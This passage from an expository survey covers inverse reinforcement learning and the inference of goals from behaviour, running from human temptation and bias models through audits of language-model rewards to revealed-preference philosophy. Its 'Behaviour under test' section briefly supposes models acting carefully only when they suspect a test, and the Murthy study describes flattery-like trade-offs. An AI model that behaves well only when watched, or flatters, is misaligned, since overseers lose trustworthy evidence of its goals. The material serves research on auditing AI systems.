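*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its examples are set in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one episode, a diner takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whatever he prefers, because he should have walked on if he wanted the café, and the other branch was closer if he wanted doughnuts.

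Temptation can explain this behaviour. Evans and colleagues replace the usual discounting with *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$ per day, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55. But \$110 after 31 days (worth \$3.44) beats \$100 after 30 days (\$3.23), so someone who discounts this way makes plans and then abandons them. A *naive* diner doesn't foresee this and sets off for the café past the doughnuts, while a *sophisticated* diner does and takes a longer route, like the diner in another episode.

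The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer together what the diner likes, which shops he believes are open, how steeply he discounts, whether he foresees his own lapses and how noisy his choices are. For each quantity, all values within a limited range start out equally probable. From the first episode, the observer infers either that the diner's choices are very noisy or that he is naive about his lapses and prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

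In three episodes, the diner eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. When the model includes temptation, the probability that he prefers the café is 0.59.

They compared these conclusions with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 per cent thought that the diner preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is consistent with an even split, but it is far from the result that counting meals would give. In another experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations of a single episode, knowing that the diner had accurate information and having seen him go to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to temptation, or to avoiding it. When 71 others saw an episode without that background and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false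 beliefs and plain preferences more often. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

The agreement shows that the model interprets behaviour much as people do. It doesn't show that either is right, because the diner is invented and has no true preference to check against. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. The model also depends on a list of possible errors that they wrote beforehand, so it wouldn't identify the reason if a diner avoided the café because he owed the owner money.

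Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models temptation with two reward functions instead. The names come from psychology, where system 1 stands for quick, automatic reactions and system 2 for deliberate thought. In the example, someone on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. By system 1 the doughnut is worth 1 and the kale 0. By system 2 the doughnut is worth −1 and the kale 1. The person picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

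$$r_2(a)-\psi\,\big[r_1(a^*)-r_1(a)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is the best action by system 1 and $\psi$ is the effort it takes to overrule an impulse. The kale scores $1-\psi$ and the doughnut −1, so the person eats the kale as long as $\psi$ is at most 2. If the choice is about tomorrow's snack, system 1 discounts it more heavily than system 2 does, and the temptation shrinks. With discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, anyone whose $\psi$ is between 2 and 3.3 will eat the doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

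Peysakhovich put both foods on a grid, with $\psi=5$, and simulated 50 walks from every starting square. Ordinary IRL, given the true discount factors, inferred that the dieter likes doughnuts, because walks that started next to the doughnut ended with the dieter eating it. An assistant that relied on this result would offer doughnuts to someone trying to avoid them. Two-system IRL correctly inferred that only system 1 favours the doughnut when it was also given the right model of how system 1 looks ahead. Peysakhovich tested two such models, one in which system 1 assumes it will control future choices and one in which it takes system 2's influence into account. Fitting the wrong model still put the preferences in the right order in one case, but gave the wrong result in the other.

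Peysakhovich can call the kale the dieter's *true* goal only by assuming that system 2's preferences are the person's own. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Someone else might describe the same walks as those of a person who loves doughnuts but has an overactive conscience.

### Ability

Lack of skill can mislead an observer as much as lack of knowledge. In *Beyond Goal Recognition*, Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that wants one of two gems. The agent can reach each gem by a short path past monsters or a longer, safe one. Its chance of getting past the monsters depends on a skill rating like a chess player's, and is 50 per cent for a weak agent and about 91 per cent for a strong one. Weak agents therefore learn to take the longer path.

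From partial tracks, averaged over 1,000 runs, three observers gave these probabilities to the gem that the agent was really after:

| Agent | Observer assumes a weak agent | Observer assumes a strong agent | Observer infers ability too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

An observer who was wrong about the agent's ability favoured the wrong gem. The first steps of a detour to one gem can look like a direct walk to the other. Inferring the ability as well avoids the worst of this error but leaves the observer less confident. Mantik and colleagues count the last column as a success because the most probable combination of gem and ability was the true one in both cases. For the strong agent, however, that combination had a probability of only 0.39. Adding up the probabilities for each gem gives almost exactly even odds, so the observer had learned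 almost nothing about which gem that agent was after.

Mantik and colleagues also tried the method in a more complicated world, where agents collect materials and make things. The method took some time to detect a weak agent there, because weak and strong agents begin by gathering the same wood. It also recognised agents that couldn't tell wood from grass, where one material was worth 1 and the other −1. Oddly, it became confident about which material was valuable, although the behaviour of an agent that didn't know could hardly show this. They trace the false confidence to accidental differences between the trained policies that the method used for comparison.

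The observer in these tests already has the map, the difficulty of each obstacle and a short list of possible abilities. The agents it watches also learned by the same methods it uses to predict them.

### Learning how people err

Any list of possible errors will be incomplete, and assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She misses it because people underestimate how long things take. An observer who blames steep discounting instead might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help her could then delete the draft so that she can write it again.

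Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. The theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the agent wanted in *some* of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

The first version trains a neural network on 7,000 examples with known goals until it predicts what the agent does. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward function in each of 1,000 new tasks until the prediction fits the agent's behaviour. The second version, which has no known goals, starts with a network trained to imitate simulated optimal agents. It adjusts the network and the goals together to fit 8,000 examples of the biased agent's behaviour.

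Averaged over the 12 simulated agents, the version with known goals earned 90 per cent of the possible reward and the version without them earned 86 per cent. Assuming Boltzmann choice earned 80 per cent, and assuming optimal choice earned 67 per cent. Without the optimal starting point, the version without known goals earned about 3 per cent. This drop illustrates the theorem in an ordinary experiment, since the network could not infer an agent's goal from its choices without some reason to think the agent was competent.

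Shah and colleagues were nevertheless rather discouraged. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, the score for an optimal agent rose from about 87 to 98 per cent, a larger gain than they had got from learning the biases. Their full results are more encouraging than that comparison suggests. The same planner scored only 9 per cent on an agent with Boltzmann noise, and 72 per cent on average. Exact planning helps a lot when the assumption about the agent is nearly right, but it does not protect the observer from a wrong assumption.

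In *Supervised reward inference*, Schwarzer and colleagues drop the planner and train a network directly on behaviour paired with known rewards. The network takes a few recordings of an agent and a possible state, and outputs the reward for that state. It is not told whether the agents are rational, biased or perverse. They prove that the network will output the average reward function given by Bayes' rule if it is flexible enough, has unlimited data and is trained perfectly. The new behaviour must also come from the same source as the training examples.

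They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 recordings for each. The score is 1 if the arm (or the object it has to move) ends up at its target, and 0 if it gets no closer than it started:

| Task | What the recordings show | Score with inferred reward | Score with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Arm circles around a wrong point | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick up an object and place it | Arm circles around a wrong point | 0.78 | 0.90 |
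| Pick up an object and place it | Arm only reaches towards the target | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Ordinary imitation, GAIL and AIRL all scored 0 or less on these tasks, unsurprisingly, because they treat the recordings as attempts to do the task, and in the last row the arm never picks anything up. In another test the arm reached for a point displaced from the real target or, in the extreme case, for the target's mirror image. The method did well there too, because a consistent displacement can be undone. The mirrored arm resembles the perverse woman in the hallway, and the network can infer its goal because the training examples show the real target of such an arm.

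The method also scored close to the maximum for every agent in Shah and colleagues' grids, always matching or beating their version with known goals. But it needs a lot of data. On the harder task with the circling arm, cutting the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the arm might go, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to places where nothing useful happens, and RL then found them.

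All the behaviour in these tests came from simulated agents whose goals the researchers had set. With people, someone would have to supply the goals. An experimenter can tell volunteers to reach for a cup and reasonably assume that they want to reach it. It is harder to see who could label a few thousand careers or marriages with what the people in them really wanted. Biases may also not carry over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks, so a network that has learned how volunteers err when reaching for cups may not predict how they err with money.

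## Fitting goals to language models and AI agents

The developers of an AI system usually know exactly which reward function they trained it on, whereas nobody has a written specification of what a person wants. Inferring the system's goal from its behaviour may therefore seem unnecessary.

But the reward function is used only during training. It determines how training changes the policy, which afterwards chooses actions without it. Suppose engineers train an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit door it meets happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors will earn the full reward, and so will one that heads for anything red. The two will behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and red furniture. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Training is therefore another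 environment in which several goals fit the agent's behaviour equally well.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents trained by reinforcement learning end up with. They trained 108 agents in small mazes that each contained one rewarded object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to seek a single object, and the other 96 were then trained again with a red or black object as the goal. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

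For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the Boltzmann formula to predict choices from the scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the object chosen more often for 89.7 per cent of the test pairs. This is a good result for a fitted goal, especially since nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. The test only covered new pairings, though, because every object in the test pairs had also appeared in other pairs.

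The scores differed from what the latest reward function would suggest. Agents generally gave more weight to an object's shape than its colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after a second round of training that no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the feature new to the second goal much less, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Language models also go through several rounds of training, but small maze agents are only weak evidence about them.

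### Text as a decision problem

To fit a goal to a language model, the observer first has to describe writing as an MDP. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the usual description, which specifies everything except the reward function. The state is all the text so far, including the user's prompt. An action is the choice of the next *token* (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. After "The color of the sky", for example, a model might choose "is" and then "blue". An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A discount factor below 1 amounts to a preference for short answers.

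In some ways a language model is an ideal subject. The observer knows the transitions exactly and can run the model on any prompt as often as they like. If the model is open, they can also read the exact probability of every token, which removes the sampling noise. The goal remains ambiguous, though, because a reward equal to the log-probability of each token still fits perfectly.

Potential shaping also takes an extreme form here. A text can be built in only one order, so if there is no discounting, the observer can move all the reward to the last token without changing the behaviour. The observer therefore cannot tell from a model's letters, however many there are, whether it values a polite opening for its own sake or only as part of a polite letter.

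Researchers who audit language models often treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, so the episode lasts one step. This leaves no planning to do, so the observer doesn't need RL to predict behaviour from a goal. But this simplification also leaves out anything the model does now for the sake of a later turn in the conversation.

### Recovering a known reward

The most direct test of the method is to train a model on a known reward and try to recover that reward from the model's output. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with two small Pythia language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RL to make the models less toxic, taking the reward from a classifier that scores text for toxicity. They then looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal features that scored the trained model's non-toxic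 outputs above the original model's toxic ones.

On 500 held-out labelled sentences, the recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 84.2 per cent for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger one. This was slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the true reward, so the recovered reward wasn't an exact copy, which would have made the same mistakes. The researchers had also paired non-toxic examples with toxic ones, which in effect specified the property to look for. An auditor who didn't know the training objective couldn't have sorted the outputs this way.

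As a second check, they trained the original models again, this time on the recovered reward, and measured the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before RL | RL with the true reward | RL with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The results from the smaller model are reasonable evidence that the recovered reward works. The results from the larger model show little, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour. Neither check tested whether the recovered reward could predict what the trained model itself would write in response to a new prompt.

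The fitting procedure ran for 60 rounds and produced a different reward function after each one. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits their purpose. But an auditor trying to identify this particular model's goal can't choose a version that way.

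Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions. Each piece of evidence is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one from the model before RL and one from the model after it. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and Boltzmann choice with a fixed rationality parameter gives the probability that the trained model's answer ranks higher. The prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, which they update on the answer pairs using Bayes' rule. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it.

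This audit comes closer to predicting behaviour. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the other answer 75 per cent of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With a reward for helpfulness instead of low toxicity, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models. Even the true reward would presumably score below 100 per cent, since RL doesn't improve every answer.

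The researchers also fed in the evidence in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. This made the posterior far narrower than a single round did, but accuracy was about the same (75.2 per cent, against 76.0 for the single round). They take the narrowing as evidence that the rounds resolve the ambiguity, but Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation. A narrow posterior also can't reveal a goal that depends on something the features leave out.

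Retraining revealed differences between the inferred rewards that were not visible in the accuracy figures. The original model, when trained on the reward inferred after the first round, learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. When it was trained on the rewards from later rounds, its text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Retraining is a demanding test because RL pushes the model towards whatever the inferred reward overrates, including text unlike anything in the original evidence.

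Bou and colleagues suggest that an auditor can use the remaining uncertainty to tell when not to trust the inferred goal. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers. The variance of the inferred reward was higher for an affected answer than for an unaffected one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, while a toxicity score did little better than chance. The variance also rose almost exactly in line with the answer's distance from the training data. Much of that follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features become more extreme. The variance is useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it would flag such text whatever the model's goal was.

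In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group, present a related method that focuses on the pairs the current reward function gets wrong or nearly ties, and requires a larger margin on them. They report that the learned reward is closer to the known true reward than the one standard IRL produces, and that retraining on it lowers toxicity nearly as much as retraining on the true reward. They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying all the rewards by a large enough number will satisfy any margin. Unless something limits the size of the rewards, the requirements mostly rule out smaller versions of the same goals.

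All of these models are tiny by current standards, and in each case the researchers were looking for one simple reward they had chosen themselves.

### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

Commercial models have no single published reward to compare with. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a model that psychologists had developed to explain why people are polite. Suppose a friend asks how you liked her cake, which you would give one star out of five. You can answer with one of four descriptions or their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "not amazing", which is true but lets her hope that you thought the cake was decent.

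The psychologists' model is Boltzmann choice with three features. The probability of saying $u$ when your real opinion is $s$ is

$$P(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big)$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the listener could work out your opinion from the phrase, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how good an opinion she would infer. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the phrase makes you *seem* to strike a certain balance between informing and pleasing her. The number $\phi$ describes that balance, from 0 (only pleasing) to 1 (only informing).

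The researchers fitted these numbers to the choices of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, which are now several generations old. Letting the models reason before answering raised $\phi$ by about 0.2, so their choices appeared to give more weight to informing.

There was no true reward to check the fitted numbers against. The researchers also told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, which gives a partial check because an instruction is a known change to the goal. The fitted numbers shifted in interpretable ways, and by more than they do in people who receive the same instructions. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on seeming kind but little on informing the listener or on her actual feelings, a pattern the researchers had proposed as a sign of flattery. Nobody has yet confirmed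 this reading with models trained to flatter.

The fitted numbers did predict choices that the researchers had held back, with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for numbers drawn at random. Random numbers are easy to beat, and a simple table of how often each model picks each phrase would have been a harder test. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that goals chosen to describe people may not be the ones that best describe a language model. If so, the fit will still return three weights that look just as meaningful.

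They also followed two open models, Qwen and Llama, through eight training runs with different feedback data and algorithms. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data, which fits with how early goals persisted in the maze agents.

### Agents that move through a world

An agent that takes many steps gives the observer more behaviour to study. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. They already knew the intended goal, so they compared the model's moves with the best ones instead of inferring a goal. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant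 difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

Some grids contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

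An observer who considers only the goal square will treat the detours as noise, while one who adds a feature for the key will infer a small reward for keys. But the prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, so the detours may instead reflect a belief that a key would be needed. The observer therefore has to know what the agent believes, as with the visitor who wrongly thought the book was out on loan.

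Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in the same model. They recorded 3,194 decisions on a grid with a key and a locked door, and used IRL to infer how much the model valued each state. They calculated each value as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and predicted moves using Boltzmann choice over the values of the possible next states.

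In states the fitting procedure had not seen, the inferred values predicted 45.2 per cent of the language model's moves when it reasoned first. When the researchers forced it to move without reasoning, the values predicted only 29.2 per cent, barely better than guessing randomly among four directions. The researchers had no known reward function to compare the values with, but they did run a control in a four-room grid. When they fitted the same kind of model to the best moves instead of the language model's own, accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The method could therefore represent a sensible goal, but the language model's behaviour didn't follow one closely enough for the method to find it.

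In a separate analysis of the reasoning, the move the model currently favoured was among the best available 76.7 per cent of the time. Simply assuming that the model's goal was to reach the goal square would probably have predicted its moves better than the inferred values did. Okcu and colleagues call the result an inferred preference structure, not the model's true values.

Part of the difficulty is that the model doesn't always act on what it knows. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who assumed that it acts on what it knows might conclude that it wanted to hit the wall. Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those that would be best given its estimated beliefs and values, even though the researchers could decode its location less accurately afterwards. The improvement therefore didn't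 seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid.

The moves also depended heavily on the text just before them. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added one sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When that choice differed from the move the model eventually made in the original run, the model always switched if it had given the original move a probability below 0.7. It switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the probability was at least 0.95. An observer who leaves the reasoning out of the state has to treat these switches as random error.

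### Learning a reward in order to train a model

Developers also use IRL to train language models, by learning a reward from examples of good text and then training a model with that reward. As with the helicopter, the reward doesn't have to be anybody's real goal, as long as the trained model writes well.

Copying the examples is simpler, and developers usually begin that way. Sun and van der Schaar explain that it may not be enough, because after one mistake a copying model is in a situation that the examples don't cover, so it makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the text's length. A model that errs on 0.1 per cent of tokens in familiar text could make about 40 mistakes in 200 tokens, compared with 0.2 if it could practise on its own text and learn the right continuation there. A reward function lets a model practise like this,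 although it gives scores instead of corrections. Developers can also use it to choose the best of several answers without further training. In the survey's terms, learning a reward from people's comparisons between answers also counts as IRL.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the length, and the share of the text devoted to each of several topics. A classifier learns to distinguish example answers from the model's own. It has 44 weights, one for each feature, each feature's square and each product of a pair of features. The more an answer resembles the examples, the higher its reward. Like GAIL, PARED alternates between updating the classifier and training the model.

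Despite the paper's title, the examples came from other AI systems, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The main experiment used 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Another AI model then compared the results with the original model's answers to new prompts:

| Training | Share of comparisons won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
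| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Copying only | 79.0% |
| Copying, then RL on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward function. PARED improved a model that had already learned by copying, rather than replacing copying. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made that model worse, so the examples contained information, missing from the scores alone, about how to balance the features.

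The experiment had no known reward to recover. On new prompts, the classifier was good at telling GPT-5.1's answers from a model's own, but it was much less useful for choosing between answers from the same model. The answer it scored highest out of 16 beat a randomly chosen one in only 58.2 per cent of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much. The learned reward also describes how the examples differ from what the model already does. If the examples and the model's own answers were equally helpful, helpfulness might get no weight, however much whoever wrote the examples cared about it.

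### Behaviour under test

Most of the evidence about a model's goals comes from tests, and recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. The suspicion may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the observer will be fitting a goal to how the model behaves when it thinks it may be watched. A goal of being careful and a goal of being careful only when someone may be checking predict the same results in every test that the model recognises. Arghal and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that a system could behave well because this happens to serve some other goal. Since more tests of the same kind won't help, the observer needs behaviour from situations that the model takes to be ordinary use.

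A model may also have no single goal, because training meant to shape its character could work in some contexts and not in others. If a model is careful when it gives medical advice and careless when it writes code, a goal fitted to both will describe it as moderately careful, which is wrong in both contexts. Pooling the visits of several people causes the same problem, but with a model the observer may not know which behaviour to group together.

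An observer who fits a separate goal to each context can't predict behaviour in an untested context. A better check is to fit the goal in one context and use it to predict behaviour in another. The toxicity audits instead mostly tested the recovered rewards on the same kind of text used to fit them.

### Evidence from inside the model

An observer who can read a model's internal activations may be able to answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. If the activations showed that GPT-OSS-20B expected the useless key to open something, its detour would come from a mistaken belief rather than a desire for keys. If they reliably showed when a model suspects it is being tested, the observer could separate those episodes from the rest and check whether the same goal fits both.

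Arghal and colleagues took a first step by training *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's activations. Using these probes, they found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may have been sensible given that map. After the model reasoned, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move.

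A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues could predict quite well from a set of activations how decided the model was about its next move. But when they pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as after a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Other edits might work better, but until one does, an observer who finds something inside a model that looks like a goal still has to show that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way the new goal predicts.

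## When a best-fitting goal is a preference

Suppose an observer fits a goal to a hundred visits, and the goal, which assigns 1 to the book and 0 to the snack, predicts the next hundred well. People who then say that the visitor prefers the book usually expect more than good predictions. They also expect, for instance, that she would agree if asked or be pleased if they brought her the book, and a good fit guarantees neither.

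### Revealed preference

Economists have argued about this step since 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics because nobody knew how to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he wanted to define preferences in terms of choices, without referring to mental states.

The basic rule of the theory that grew out of this, *revealed preference*, is that someone who picks one option over another must not pick the second when she could have had the first. A shopper breaks this rule if she buys two coffees when coffee costs £2 and buns cost £1, and two buns when the prices are swapped. Each time, she could have bought the other pair for half the money. No fixed ranking explains both choices, unless she likes the two pairs equally.

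*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how a programme that set out to do without utility ended up with tools for calculating it, after Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from any finite list of consistent choices. As in IRL, economists now set up a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from people's choices among some options, and use the result to predict choices among other options.

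The main difference is in what the observer sees. A shopper's choice directly ranks one basket of goods above another. The visitor at the entrance chooses to go right, which by itself reveals only that she prefers right to left. To infer that she wants the book, the observer has to work out where "right" leads and what she will do next, so IRL needs assumptions about her patience and planning that the shopper's case doesn't. However, IRL can assign a value to outcomes that nobody can simply choose, such as winning a tennis match. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, finds the weakness of revealed preference especially clear in games, because players must have preferences among outcomes that no player can pick alone. He thinks economists should abandon the notion. In his view, they were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they had to avoid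 mentioning subjective states.

### What choices leave out

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam does next time. Beck concludes that preferences can't be the same thing as choices, because a change of belief can change the choice without changing the preference.

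An observer can sometimes measure a belief separately. If the visitor can choose between a bet that pays £1 if the book is in and one that pays £1 if it is out, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. This still requires an assumption about her preferences, but only that she wants the pound, which is much safer than assuming that she knows the facts.

Choices also depend on what else is on offer. Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. Neither a fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" nor Boltzmann choice can explain this. If she takes a lone apple one time in ten, Boltzmann choice predicts that she will take one of two apples only 18 per cent of the time. Her behaviour makes sense once we know she thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can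 tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

The observer can repair the model by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple". Thoma describes a similar case, in which someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. But if options are described finely enough, no two choices involve the same options, and any behaviour is consistent. The observer therefore needs some idea of which differences matter to the person before fitting the model.

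Sen's best-known objection is that people sometimes act against their own preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. It is sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick and you act to stop it, and commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to act. Suppose the visitor goes to the book every week because she promised to look something up for a neighbour, though she would much rather stay at home. A reward of 1 for the book predicts her visits perfectly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she would like a copy for her birthday.

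Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, reports that defenders of revealed preference think Sen's arguments don't undermine the modern theory, because it leaves out people's motives without denying that they exist. This defence is fair as long as people use the fitted preferences only for prediction.

### A summary, a state of mind or a guide

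In a 1977 essay, Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ranking and expect it to describe her choices, her interests and her view of what she should do. People use fitted goals just as loosely. They may use one to summarise behaviour, to make a claim about a person's mind, or to advise her on what would be good for her, and each use needs different evidence.

A goal that only summarises behaviour needs only to predict it. The observer should set aside some of the observed behaviour, preferably from changed circumstances, and check that the goal predicts it better than something simpler, such as a table of how often she took each action. If several goals give the same predictions in every situation of interest, any of them will do. But a summary can't explain her behaviour. Beck points out that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, "she went right because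 she prefers the book" just means that she went right because she goes right.

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the view that preferences, like electrons, are real phenomena that we can't observe directly. On this view, the observer needs evidence that something in the visitor influences her across tasks, combines with whatever she currently believes, and changes her behaviour when it changes. One test is to tell her that the book has moved to the room on the left. If she wants the book, she should go left at once, but if she only has a habit of going right, she will probably keep going right for a while. What she says about herself and measurements of her brain are also evidence.

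Nobody has to find the preference in a particular place in her brain. On functionalism, as Beck describes it, anything that plays the right role between beliefs and actions counts as the preference, whatever it consists of. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, takes a middle position, on which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. He thinks this explains why economists are so reluctant to say what preferences are. If he is right, the test with the moved book already provides most of what the observer needs.

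More is needed to treat the goal as a guide to what is good for her, as Oesterheld's proposal for ethics would do with fitted utility functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people believe that satisfying just any preference makes someone better off, though several philosophers defend refined versions of the idea. One refinement counts only the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. The observer can collect evidence about those preferences by giving her the facts, or by asking her later whether she regrets what she did. But the observer has to assume that her considered view is the one that matters, because that is a normative claim and behaviour can't establish it.

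### How people infer goals

People infer preferences from behaviour all the time, and usually manage well enough. Whether that justifies the inference depends on how they make it and how often they are right.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, compared people's judgements with those of a model that works much like IRL. Sixteen people were told that a dot was an intelligent alien with a goal, then watched it move through a maze towards one of three marked squares. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each square was to be the goal. The model computed a route to each square, used Boltzmann choice to allow for errors, and applied Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

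Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked round the wall when the gap offered a short cut to square B, viewers thought B was less likely to be the alien's goal than they did when there was no gap. They were apparently considering what an alien that wanted B would have done.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien had been after at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths to a single goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues tried three versions of the model and a simple rule that looks only at the alien's last move. The figures are correlations with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

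| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Stops on the way allowed | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it going now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where was it going earlier? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which route will it take next? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

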